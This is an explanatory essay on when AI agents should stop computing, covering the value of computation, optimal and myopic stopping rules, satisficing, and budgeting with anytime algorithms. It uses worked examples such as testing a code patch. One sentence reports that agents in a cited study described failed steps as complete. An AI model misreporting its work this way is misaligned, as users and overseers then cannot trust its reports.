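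About 9% of patches that pass the first test are still wrong, so the agent would benefit from a check that could find them. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of perfect computation as the gain from getting the final answer instantly and without using any resources. For the patch, the equivalent is a check that never makes mistakes. Before any test, it would be worth 3 points, because the agent would collect 10 points in the 70% of cases where the patch is right and lose nothing in the rest, for an average of 7 instead of 4. After a pass, it would be worth about 0.9 points. The agent can therefore reject any further check that would use more than 0.9 points, without estimating how reliable the check is.

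An agent would rarely know its chance of success as exactly as 70%, but it often doesn't need to. With this test and these payoffs, the first test is worth running whenever the agent's confidence is between about 23% and 83%. The agent should abandon the patch untested below that range and submit it untested above. So an agent that can tell "probably right" from "almost certainly right" could often make the correct choice. But a badly overconfident agent that believed the same patch was 95% likely to be right would skip a test that was worth running, because it would calculate that even a failed test would leave it 70% confident.

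### The whole sequence of choices

The formula values one computation at a time. To describe a whole run, Hay and colleagues define a metalevel decision problem. It is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices in which each move leads, with some probability, to a new state and a reward. The problem has four parts:

- A state is the list of results that the agent has obtained so far. The list starts empty.
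- In each state, the agent can perform one of the available computations or stop.
- A computation costs *c* and adds its result to the list. The probability of each result depends on the results already there.
- Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of the best action, given all the results on the list.

A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. Its value is the average payoff on stopping, minus *c* times the average number of computations. In the patch example, "submit at once" is a policy worth 4. "Test once, then submit after a pass and abandon after a failure" is worth 5.7 − 0.5 = 5.2. The best policy has the highest value. A stopping rule is the part of a policy that determines in which states the agent stops. Hay and colleagues note that a budget or deadline fits into the same scheme if the state also records the time or money already spent.

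The number of possible states grows quickly, but sometimes a summary of the results is enough. With identical, independent tests, only the numbers of passes and failures matter. *Learning to select computations* defines the state as the agent's belief rather than the list of results behind it. In one of the paper's examples, an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches, and can run slow simulations of the damage to each city. Her state is a set of beliefs about how likely each city is to suffer serious damage. Each simulation updates her belief about one city, and stopping means ordering the evacuations that look best.

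A language-model agent's results consist of error messages, file contents and its own earlier reasoning, which can't be reduced to a few counts. The agent will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so nobody can list the states and calculate the best policy. An agent that compacts its context may also drop a result it used computation to get, whereas in Hay and colleagues' definition the list of results only gets longer.

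The definition also implies that a computation's value depends on every option the agent has, including options the computation reveals nothing about. Hay and colleagues show this with three actions. The first is equally likely to yield −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to yield 0.25 or 1.75, and the third yields a known amount. The agent can give up 0.2 to learn exactly what either of the first two yields.

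Suppose the third action yields 0. Without further information, the agent would choose the second action, which has the highest average, at 1. Investigating it wouldn't change that choice, because even if it turned out to yield only 0.25, it would still beat the averages of the others. Investigating the first action is worth 0.25, before subtracting the computation it takes, because that action might yield 1.5. Now suppose the third action yields 1. The agent can switch to it if the second turns out to yield less, so investigating the second is now worth 0.375 and becomes the better investigation, even though nothing about the first two actions has changed. Similarly, a coding agent with a reliable fallback has more reason to test its preferred approach than one that would have to use that approach anyway.

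The definition sets the payoff for stopping at what the agent expects from its best action, not what the action actually delivers. *Learning to select computations* points out that the two are equal on average if the agent's model of the world is unbiased. If the model is biased, the agent can follow the best policy for its own beliefs and still stop at the wrong time. This may partly explain why agents in *Multi-step SWE* described their work as complete in about half of the steps that failed.

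### Putting quality and cost on one scale

The formula subtracts the cost of a step of thinking from the improvement it makes to a decision, so both have to be in the same units. Horvitz defines comprehensive utility as the value of the result minus the cost of the reasoning that produced it.

For an agent, part of the cost is money. A typical step in a coding session costs about 4 cents at the prices given earlier, but delay often costs more. Suppose a point in the patch example is worth $4 to the user, so the test's 0.5 points are worth $2. If the user values their time at $10 an hour, a 4-cent step that keeps them waiting for twelve minutes would also cost about $2. Almost all of that cost would come from the wait, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce it.

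The value of a further step also depends on what the same resources could have done elsewhere. Horvitz gives the example of computer memory, which other procedures can't use while one procedure holds it. The equivalent for Codex might be one of its six threads. If another task is waiting, using a thread to recheck a finished patch delays that task, and whatever the task loses by waiting counts against the recheck. If nothing is waiting, there is no such loss, so the same check may be worth running only when no other task needs the thread.

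Delay doesn't always reduce a result's value by a fixed amount per minute. Horvitz distinguishes urgency, where the loss grows with time, steadily or otherwise, from a deadline, where waiting loses nothing until a certain moment, after which the result may be worthless. The two can also be combined, as when losses start to grow only after an initial period. Suppose the user can accept patches for only ten more minutes and the test takes fifteen. By running the test, the agent would lose all 4 points that submitting now is worth.

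Sometimes the harm from delay depends on what the agent is trying to find out. In the ventilator example, Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure. They therefore have to make the utility of treating her fall over time, rather than subtract a fixed amount for each second, and this also moves the threshold for treatment. An agent investigating a reported security flaw is in a similar position, because a slow investigation does little harm if the report is false and a lot if it is true.

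Quality and cost can be measured on any scale, as long as it is the same scale for both. If someone scored a right patch as +1 and a wrong one as −1 but left the cost of the test at 0.5, the test would appear to gain only 0.17, and the agent would skip it. The patch and the test would not have changed, but the new scores would have accidentally made testing ten times as expensive relative to success. A benchmark score or a percentage of tests passed has the same problem unless someone has said what a point is worth in money or time.

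The theory doesn't determine that rate, because it depends on what the user wants. Suppose a wrong patch loses 30 points instead of 10, perhaps because it would go into a payment system. The agent should then submit only if the patch is at least 75% likely to be right. If the patch has passed one test, failing the second would lower that probability to 57%, and the agent would abandon the patch. The second test can now change the decision, so its value rises from −0.5 to about +0.7. The evidence and the test are the same in both cases, so the agent couldn't learn which penalty applies by inspecting the code.

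In 1987 Horvitz and his colleagues were asking intensive-care and pathology specialists how they traded off speed, accuracy and clarity, to build those judgements into their programs. A coding agent given only a $5 spending cap has much less information about its user's priorities. The cap limits total spending but doesn't indicate whether finding a bug is worth the third dollar.

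## Does a rule that weighs benefit against cost always stop?

An agent that follows the optimal policy will eventually stop if payoffs have an upper limit and every computation costs at least some fixed amount. Hay and colleagues proved this and put an upper limit on the average number of computations such an agent performs. Their theorem doesn't limit the number in any single run, and without those two conditions an agent may never stop.

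### A limit on the average

The proof is short. The agent could always stop at once and take the action that looks best, so the best policy must do at least as well as that. No amount of computing can improve the final choice by more than perfect information would. On average, then, the agent can't spend more on computation than perfect information is worth to it. Dividing by the cost *c* of one computation gives the limit:

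expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*

A policy with any chance of computing forever has an infinite expected cost, which no bounded payoff can offset. So the best policy stops with probability one.

In the patch example, a perfect check was worth 3 points before any testing and each test cost 0.5 points, so the best policy runs at most six tests on average. The limit is often loose. If further work could add at most $40 to the value of a task and each step costs at least 4 cents, the limit is 1,000 steps, but the best policy may need far fewer. The argument still holds if steps become more expensive as the context grows, because *c* can be the cost of the cheapest step.

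The average is over the outcomes the agent expects, so the theorem is a safeguard only if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs and learns from its results. If an agent believes each retry of a command has a 50% chance of success and never revises that belief, it expects to finish in about two tries but will retry forever if the command can't succeed.

### No limit on a single run

Hay and colleagues use a choice between two options to show that a single run can be arbitrarily long. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent initially considers the two rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. After five of each, the agent again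 considers the two rates equally likely.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and each toss costs 0.005. The best policy is then to keep tossing until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, two more tosses produce another tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, apparently by mistake.) The average run takes only 3.6 tosses, but about 1 run in 3,300 is still tied after 20. Because another tie is always possible, there is no upper limit on the length of a run.

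Some of these runs cost more than the decision is worth. Knowing the true rate would add about 0.083 to the expected payoff, and 17 tosses cost more than that. About 1 run in 660 goes past this point, and the agent is right to continue. It can't recover what it has spent, and at a tie it faces the same choice as at the start, so if the first toss was worthwhile, the next one is too. A hard limit equal to the value of the decision would end these runs even though another toss would be as useful as the first.

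The limit on the average run length does keep very long runs rare. At most one run in ten can last at least ten times as long as the limit. If more did, those runs alone would push the average above the limit.

### Looking one step ahead

To find the best policy, an agent has to consider every sequence of results it might see. The myopic rule is much simpler, because it values each computation as if it were the last.

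When the myopic rule favours continuing, the best policy continues too. Computing once and then stopping is itself a policy, so if it beats stopping now, the best policy must too. But the reverse doesn't hold, so the myopic rule can make an agent stop too early.

In the coin example, a myopic agent tosses once and stops. If that toss was a success, another success would confirm its choice, and a failure would bring back the tie, at which both options are equally good. Since no single toss can help, the agent never gets the two-toss lead that would help. It earns about 0.523 on average, compared with 0.532 under the best policy.

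The patch example shows a larger loss. If the first test fails, the agent is 23% confident in the patch, and its best immediate action is to abandon it, which is worth 0. A second test would pass with probability 0.358. A pass would raise the agent's confidence to 57%, at which submitting is worth 1.35. After a second failure, the agent would abandon the patch. The second test is therefore worth 0.358 × 1.35 − 0.5 = −0.016, so a myopic agent abandons the patch without running it.

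Now suppose the agent plans to run a third test if the second one passes. A pass on the third test, which has probability 0.597, would raise the agent's confidence to 86% and make submitting worth 7.10. If the third test failed, the agent would abandon the patch. Passing the second test would then be worth 0.597 × 7.10 − 0.5 = 3.74, instead of 1.35, and the whole plan is worth 0.358 × 3.74 − 0.5, or about +0.84. The longer plan is worth more because one pass barely makes up for the earlier failure, and a second pass makes submitting much more valuable.

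Allowing any number of tests raises the value only slightly further, to about 0.95. If the first test passes, the myopic rule is correct, because even the best plan that begins with a second test is worth about 0.06 less than submitting immediately.

### When later steps can only be worth less

The myopic rule fails in both examples because a step that isn't worth taking alone can lead to a position where the next step is. After a failure and a pass, the agent is 57% confident, which is within the 23% to 83% range where a single test is worth running. But Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state the agent could still reach, the best policy also stops now.

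Statisticians call a problem monotone if, once the myopic rule favours stopping, it will keep favouring it whatever the agent observes. Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1961. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's course text on optimal stopping, proves that the myopic rule is optimal for such problems when the number of steps is limited. The proof works backwards from the point where the rule favours stopping and only one step is left. The myopic comparison then covers everything that could still happen, so stopping is optimal. With two steps left, the agent knows it would stop after the next one, so it again has only one step to weigh. The same argument applies to three steps, and so on back to the present.

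In a simple case, an agent estimates a program's average running time by timing it repeatedly, and its loss is the square of the error in its estimate. If the running times vary randomly with a variance of 1 and the agent has no prior information, its expected loss after *n* runs is 1/*n*. Another run reduces the expected loss by 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), whatever time that run records. If each run costs 0.0001, the agent should stop after 100 runs, and looking further ahead wouldn't change that decision.

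The same reasoning gives some problems a firm ceiling. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known payoff λ and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every rate equally likely. After *n* simulations with *s* successes, the agent's estimate of the rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Another simulation is worth most when this estimate equals λ, because then any movement matters. With probability λ the simulation succeeds and raises the estimate by (1 − λ)/(*n* + 3), so its expected benefit is λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). Once that is no greater than *c*, the myopic rule favours stopping. Since *n* can only increase, it will favour stopping in every later state too. The best policy therefore performs at most

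λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3

simulations. With λ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.001, the ceiling is 247. The average is at most 125, because knowing the exact rate would be worth 0.125.

The coin example has no such ceiling because each toss doubles or halves the odds, however many came before, whereas here the 200th simulation hardly moves an estimate based on 199 others. A ceiling also makes it practical to calculate the best policy. With at most 247 simulations, there are only about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures to consider. Hay's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, develops further bounds on the number of computations.

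The monotone condition helps mathematicians solve newer stopping problems. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) mentions the odds algorithm, a method for stopping at the last success in a series of trials. But many problems aren't monotone, and in those an agent may have to look many steps ahead. In an example from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, someone estimates how often a rare event happens, expecting it about once in 100 observations. At a certain cost per observation, a rule that looks one or two steps ahead stops before making any observations. It is better to make one observation and then either stop or continue to a total of 41. The first observation will probably show no event, but if it does show one, the original estimate was probably too low, and many more observations become worthwhile.

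### Looking further at one option

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy to correct the myopic rule's early stopping. It applies when the agent has several options and each computation provides information about only one of them. For each option, the agent finds the best plan that investigates only that option, for any number of steps, and uses its current estimates for the others. It takes the first step of the most valuable plan, or stops if no plan is worth more than stopping.

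In the patch example, the blinkered policy is the best policy because every test concerns the patch and abandoning it is always worth 0. It continues after the failed test because it accounts for the option of running a third test if the second succeeds. In general, the blinkered policy is at least as good as the myopic rule, and whenever it continues, the best policy does too. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of options, since the agent solves a separate problem for each one.

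Hay and colleagues simulated choices among 25 options of unknown quality. They scored each method by how far its choice fell short of the best option, plus a penalty for each sample it took. The blinkered policy clearly beat the other methods across a wide range of penalties. As the penalty shrank, the myopic rule stopped improving because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

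The blinkered policy can still stop too early when the agent needs to investigate two options together. Suppose a coding agent has two designs. The first is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and the second 1.5 or 5.5. Investigating only the first wouldn't change the agent's choice, because even at 4 it beats the second design's average of 3.5. Investigating only the second wouldn't either, because 5.5 is less than the first design's average of 6. But in a quarter of cases, investigating both would reveal that the second is better by 1.5. Investigating both is therefore worth 0.375 before costs, but a blinkered agent would investigate neither.

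All these calculations require probabilities that a program may not have. For the board game Go, Hay and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the value of another simulation. For a move other than the current favourite, this limit depends on how much better the move could be, how many simulations it has already had, and how likely it is to overtake the favourite. The program stops when every move's limit is below the cost of a simulation.

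The program saved unused simulations for later turns, so using one now meant giving up its later value. The researchers couldn't calculate that value, so they set it by trial and error. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against one that used UCT, a standard search method. It also chose its simulations differently, so better stopping doesn't explain the whole advantage. Stopping early led to bad moves when the simulation budget was small, and the saved simulations added little when it was large.

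### When waiting always pays

The limit on the average number of computations grows without bound as the cost of each one approaches zero. If computations are free, an agent that interprets their results correctly can't lose by performing another, so it has no reason to stop. An agent that ignores the price of its tokens treats computations as free, even though its user pays for them.

The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem in 1983. He asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*). *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) discusses a version in which the owner is immortal, so there is no deadline. No day is best because the wine would always be better the next day, and an owner who compares today with tomorrow will never drink it.

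There may be no best day to drink the wine even if its quality has an upper limit. Suppose the wine is worth 1 − (1/2)^*t* after *t* days. Its value never exceeds 1, but it rises every day, so without a waiting cost it is always better to wait another day. If waiting costs 0.01 a day, the owner should drink the wine after six days, because the seventh would add less than 0.01. But if the wine gains 2 points a day and waiting costs 1, there is again no best day. A best day exists if the daily improvement eventually falls below the daily cost and stays there, even if the wine's quality rises without limit.

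The risk of losing everything doesn't necessarily make such a rule stop. Suppose an agent starts with 1 point and can repeatedly flip a fair coin that triples its points on heads and takes them all on tails. Each flip increases its expected points by half, so it always has a reason to flip again. After 20 flips, it has about a one in a million chance of having anything left, and if it never stops, it is certain to end up with nothing.

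The myopic rule never favours stopping in this game, so the game counts as monotone, yet *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls the rule "the worst of all stopping rules" in such cases. Without a deadline, the rule is optimal only if the problem also resembles one with a very distant deadline. The coin game doesn't, because its best expected payoff keeps growing as the deadline moves away.

### A company that may fail

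An ordinary stopping problem is easily mistaken for one in which the rule never stops. The forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* describes a company that is worth β*t* at time *t* but has a constant chance α per unit of time of shutting down and becoming worthless. The owner has to decide when to sell. According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits at the start will wait forever and get nothing.

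But the problem does change, because the owner has more to lose as the company grows, while the chance of failure stays the same. Waiting a short period *dt* adds β*dt* to the company's value but carries a probability α*dt* of losing β*t*. The expected gain is β(1 − α*t*)*dt*, which is positive before *t* = 1/α and negative afterwards, so the owner should sell at *t* = 1/α.

Planning from the start gives the same answer. The company survives to time *T* with probability *e*^(−α*T*), so a plan to sell then has an expected payoff of β*Te*^(−α*T*), which is highest at *T* = 1/α. If the company gains $1 million a year and α is 0.1 per year, the owner should sell after ten years. At year five, the owner can take a certain $5 million or wait another year for an expected $5.43 million. At year ten, waiting another year lowers the expected payoff from $10 million to $9.95 million.

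The post considers six replies and finds none satisfactory. The one it treats most favourably is to choose the best *T* at the start and stick to it, even though the post claims that selling would be irrational once that time came. But an owner who ignored the plan and looked only ahead would also sell at 1/α. The post also argues that discounting future money or having a finite lifetime wouldn't end the procrastination. But discounting at a rate *r* brings the sale forward to 1/(α + *r*), and a finite lifetime changes nothing if it is longer than 1/α.

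The post's argument would work if the company grew exponentially, at a rate *g* greater than α. The potential gain and loss would then grow together, so waiting would be equally attractive at every moment. The owner would never sell, and the company would eventually fail. An agent deciding whether to continue therefore needs to compare its next gain with everything it could lose. For a coding agent, that might include a working patch that another edit could break.

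### Leaving it to a later self

An agent can also put off a task forever even when waiting brings no benefit. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

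The error is in how the agent trusts its later self. In the formal version, the agent departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. It also assumes that anything its later self can prove, using the same logical system, is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't contain this assumption about itself. The assumption lets the agent justify waiting forever. An agent that doesn't make it presses the button but can't approve obviously safe changes to its own code, because it can't establish that its later self will reason soundly.

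One partial solution is a numbered series of logical systems, each of which trusts only the one below it. An agent that starts at level seven can hand over to a successor seven times, after which it can't justify another handover this way. Fallenstein and Soares consider this unsatisfactory because a self-improving agent should be able to change itself indefinitely. According to a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the agent's argument passes the task along a chain that has no last member, and the button would get pressed if the chain had to end.

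They find more promise in an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next only about certain claims, including claims that something holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" for every *t*. The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, so the agent can't use its trust in later systems to justify waiting.

A penalty for delay is enough to settle the narrower question of when to stop. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and at most 1 − *c* a moment later, the agent should press it now, however much it trusts its successors.

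### Settling for good enough

If there is no best moment to stop, an agent needs another way to decide when to stop. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Schmidtz treats it as a stopping rule. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while an optimiser continues to the end of the line or until looking further isn't worth the effort. They may choose the same meal, but only the optimiser needs to estimate the chance of finding something better.

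The philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that satisficing can be rational even when looking further has no cost. His example is a person selling a house who accepts the first good offer, although they could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. Schmidtz disagrees. He imagines a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, considers both satisfactory, and prefers more money. Being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the $200,000 offer over the other, because both are satisfactory. He thinks our intuition that the seller may accept the first good offer comes from real housing markets, where waiting is risky.

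Schmidtz instead defends satisficing by looking at a person's life as a whole. Searching for a slightly better house takes time from everything else the person cares about, so someone who wants their whole life to go well will often accept "good enough" in one part of it. This is close to the idea that an agent deciding whether to run a computation should count against it what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere.

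Satisficing and weighing benefit against cost sometimes lead to the same rule. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each new offer costs $500. If the seller has an offer of $290,000, the next has a 10% chance of beating it, by $5,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is $500, the same as the cost. The seller should therefore accept the first offer of at least $290,000, however many came before. The seller acts like a satisficer with a fixed standard, but that standard comes from weighing benefit against cost. A fixed threshold of this kind also appears in work on models that refine their own answers.

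Calculating such a standard requires knowing what offers to expect. The calculation may also fail if offers have no upper limit. Ferguson and Klass study payoffs equal to the accepted offer minus the cost of all the offers seen. They point out that some stopping rules have no defined expected payoff when offers are unlimited in size. Comparing these rules with others seems to require extending standard utility theory.

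No calculation can produce the right standard for the EverBetter Wine. Schmidtz suggests that the owner set an artificial deadline, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then. By assumption, this is no better than waiting until New Year's Day, but the owner can defend picking some day because the alternative is never to drink the wine.

Schmidtz also suggests how to choose between a standard and a deadline. People who know exactly what they want should stop when they find it. One of his acquaintances listed the features he wanted in a house, resolved to buy the first with at least 85% of them, and bought the first house he saw. People who don't know exactly what they want usually do better to set a time limit and take the best option they find within it. By that advice, a coding agent asked to fix three failing tests should stop once they pass, while one asked to improve a codebase needs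 a budget.

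## What do anytime algorithms teach about budgeting an open-ended task?

A sensible budget for an open-ended task depends on how fast the work improves. AI researchers began studying this in the 1980s with anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment and tend to return better answers the longer they run. Someone who knows how fast such an algorithm improves its answer and what its time costs can calculate how long to run it and when to pause and check its progress. Agents often don't behave like anytime algorithms, and these methods apply only where they do.

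### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. One of their examples is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt, where someone hidden behind a partition puts them down at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has to decide before the object reaches the end of the belt. A program that always takes ten seconds gives no answer in time if the robot has eight, and can't use the extra time if it has thirty.

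Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that the robot could pause and resume with almost no overhead, that would return an answer whenever they stopped, and whose answers would improve with time in a well-behaved way. Horvitz had developed nearly the same idea under the name "flexible computation". He and John Breese add in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, a 1990 paper that went online in 2021, that a small cut in time should make the answer only slightly worse, and that the answer should reach the ideal one given enough time.

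A standard test case is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program can start with any tour and keep shortening it by swapping parts. If someone interrupts it, it returns its current tour. The tour's length is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell how close that is to the shortest possible length. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, point out that the best tour might have a length of 100 in one problem and 250 in another, so a length of 260 could be nearly perfect or terrible. Shlomo Zilberstein's 1996 survey of anytime algorithms therefore requires that the program be able to determine the quality of its result while it is still running, as well as that someone can measure it afterwards.

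Many of these procedures have diminishing returns, where each extra minute adds no more than the minute before. Dean and Boddy contrast this with "one-shot improvement", where the procedure produces nothing until a certain moment and then produces its full result. A search for a shorter tour can improve gradually, while fixing a bug is often closer to one-shot improvement.

### Calculating a budget

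Dean and Boddy used the term "performance profile" for a description of how the quality of a procedure's result depends on its running time. To build one, a programmer usually runs the procedure on many sample problems and records the quality at regular intervals.

Suppose the profile is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time in minutes and *k* is the speed of improvement. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, use this curve in their tutorial because it rises quickly and then flattens out. Let a perfect result be worth 10 points, let *k* be 0.5 per minute, and let each minute cost 0.5 points. The net value of stopping at time *t* is then

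10(1 − *e*^(−0.5*t*)) − 0.5*t*

At time *t*, another minute adds value at a rate of 5*e*^(−0.5*t*). The user should stop when this rate falls to the cost of 0.5, which happens when *e*^(−0.5*t*) = 0.1, or

*t* = ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 minutes

The result is then 90% of perfect and worth 9 points. Subtracting 2.3 for the time leaves 6.7.

In general, for a value *V* and a cost *c* per minute, the best stopping time is ln(*Vk*/*c*)/*k*. If *Vk* is no greater than *c*, the user shouldn't start. The best time grows only logarithmically with *V*/*c*, so doubling the value of the task or halving the cost of a minute extends the budget by just 1.4 minutes.

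The budget doesn't have to be very accurate either. Stopping after three minutes yields 6.3 points and stopping after seven yields 6.2, so an error of about two minutes loses less than a tenth of the value. A much larger error can lose all of it. After 20 minutes the result is almost perfect, but the penalty for the time spent is as large as the result's value.

### Setting the time in advance or checking progress

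This calculation sets the time before the procedure starts, which Hansen and Zilberstein call fixed allocation. If progress is uncertain, the user can still set the time in advance. For each possible time *t*, the user multiplies the utility of each quality level by the chance of having reached it, adds these up, and picks the *t* with the highest total. The alternative is monitoring, where the user or a program checks progress during the run and decides each time whether to continue.

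The possible gain from monitoring depends on what is uncertain. Suppose half of all tasks improve four times as fast (*k* = 1) as the other half (*k* = 0.25). The best fixed time is about 4.3 minutes, which gives an average of 6.08 points. A monitor that could immediately distinguish the fast tasks from the slow ones, with no overhead, would average 6.39 points, only 5% more.

Now suppose half of the tasks improve at *k* = 0.5 and the other half are impossible. The best fixed time is 3.2 minutes, which averages 2.4 points. A monitor that took a minute to detect an impossible task would average 3.1 points, or 30% more. An agent's tasks are probably closer to this case, since Bai and colleagues found that most models spend more on tasks that no model can solve. If so, progress checks are useful mainly for detecting hopeless runs early, and much less for fine-tuning the length of promising ones.

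### Deciding when to check

A monitor has to predict further progress from what it has observed so far. Hansen and Zilberstein use a dynamic performance profile, which gives the probability of reaching each quality level after a further interval, given the current level. The myopic rule is the simplest way to use this profile. They prove that the rule is optimal under a version of the monotone condition, in which the expected gain from a step never rises as quality improves and the cost of a step never falls.

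For other cases they use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible moment. Let *U*(*q*, *t*) be the utility of stopping at time *t* with quality *q*. The value of being in that position is

*V*(*q*, *t*) = the larger of *U*(*q*, *t*) and Σ Pr(*q′* | *q*, Δ*t*) · *V*(*q′*, *t* + Δ*t*)

The sum covers every quality *q′* that the procedure might reach in the next step.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can work for up to three periods and loses 1 point for each period it works. It starts with nothing usable, worth 0, and can advance to a rough draft, worth 1, and then to a finished version, worth 10. In each period, it has a 50% chance of advancing one stage. The table shows what each position is worth from then on, and the better choice.

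| Periods left | Nothing usable | Rough draft | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, stop | 1, stop | 10, stop |
| 1 | 0, stop | 4.5, continue | 10, stop |
| 2 | 1.25, continue | 6.25, continue | 10, stop |
| 3 | 2.75, continue | not possible yet | not possible yet |

With a draft and one period left, the agent has equal chances of ending with 10 points or 1, so continuing is worth 5.5 minus the 1-point penalty for the period, or 4.5. With nothing usable and one period left, an even chance of gaining 1 point doesn't justify the penalty. With nothing usable and two periods left, the agent has an even chance of reaching the position worth 4.5, so continuing is worth 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. A myopic agent would never start, because the first period by itself gains half a point on average, which is less than the penalty.

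The table assumes that the agent always knows which stage its work has reached. In practice, checking may require running a slow test suite or asking a person to look. Hansen and Zilberstein's main advance was to include a fixed penalty for each check. Their program then jointly chooses how long to run before the next pause and whether to check at that point or stop.

If each check deducts 0.2 points, working for all three periods without checking is worth 2.375 points, checking after both the first and second periods is worth 2.35, and checking only after the second is worth 2.55. A check after the first period can't change the agent's decision, because the agent has either nothing or a draft by then and should continue in both cases. After the second period, a check may show that the agent has finished or that it still has nothing usable. In both cases it should stop and avoid the deduction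 for the last period.

Greenwald and Zilberstein give a policy of this kind for a travelling salesman program with six quality levels. The program runs for five steps and then checks the quality of its tour. If the tour is at the top level, the program stops. If it is one or two levels below, the program checks after every further step, because it could soon be time to stop. If the tour is still at the lowest level, the program runs for the six remaining steps and stops without checking again.

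Calculating a policy like this takes little time, but it requires a reliable profile. Hansen and Zilberstein compiled one by solving a thousand random problems with twelve cities each. They also assume that the chance of future progress depends only on current quality. In the invented example, an agent with nothing usable after two periods therefore has the same chance of advancing as it had at the start. That is far too optimistic if the agent has spent those periods rereading the same files.

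### Predicting progress during the run

A profile compiled from past problems describes the average problem, which may be quite different from the current one. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, do not use one. About every tenth of a second, their program records the quality of the current solution and fits all the values recorded so far to a curve that rises and then levels off. The program extends the curve into the future, subtracts a penalty for the time used, and stops if no future point has higher utility than stopping now.

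They tested this on travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities. The program lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the utility it could have had by stopping at the right moment, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's policy. One-step lookahead rules lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the compiled profile, because progress often pauses before it resumes. In simulations of a robot planning a safe path, the new method scored 87 to 88 on three maps, while the older policy scored 56 to 79.

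A fitted curve can beat a policy with a proof of optimality because the proof applies only if the profile is exact. A compiled profile sorts quality and time into a few levels, and it becomes inaccurate when the program runs on a faster or busier computer. Replacing an agent's underlying model, which developers do every few months, would have a similar effect.

The fitted curve, however, requires fairly smooth progress. *Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) gives the example of an L-shaped robot that has to get past a wall with a wide gap far away and a narrow gap nearby. The planning program usually finds the long route first and refines it a little. It may then discover the narrow gap, which suddenly makes the path much shorter, but nothing in the earlier progress predicts this jump. In 20 runs on the same map, the jump came at different times, and some runs may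 never find the gap in the time allowed.

Sung and colleagues therefore go back to learning from past runs. Once a run is over, the best stopping point is known, so they train a neural network to imitate those ideal decisions, given only the progress up to each moment. An agent's designer could train a predictor of the remaining gain in the same way. Debugging is probably more like the wall with two gaps than like shortening a tour, since an agent can go an hour without measurable improvement and then find the cause of the bug.

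### When nobody knows how long the task needs

Contract algorithms need a time limit set before they start, and they return nothing useful if interrupted before then. An agent that has been promised an hour can behave the same way. It may plan a thorough redesign and be in the middle of it when the user asks for the result after 30 minutes.

According to *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), Russell and Zilberstein found a way round this in 1991. The user runs the procedure repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and keeps the result of the last completed run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If that run has length 2^*n*, the time used so far is almost

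1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*n* = 2^(*n*+1) − 1

and the longest completed run has length 2^(*n*−1). The ratio between them is

(2^(*n*+1) − 1) / 2^(*n*−1) = 4 − 1/2^(*n*−1)

which is always less than 4. For example, a user who interrupts just before minute 15 gets the result of a four-minute run. Someone who had known the deadline could have used a single run of nearly 15 minutes.

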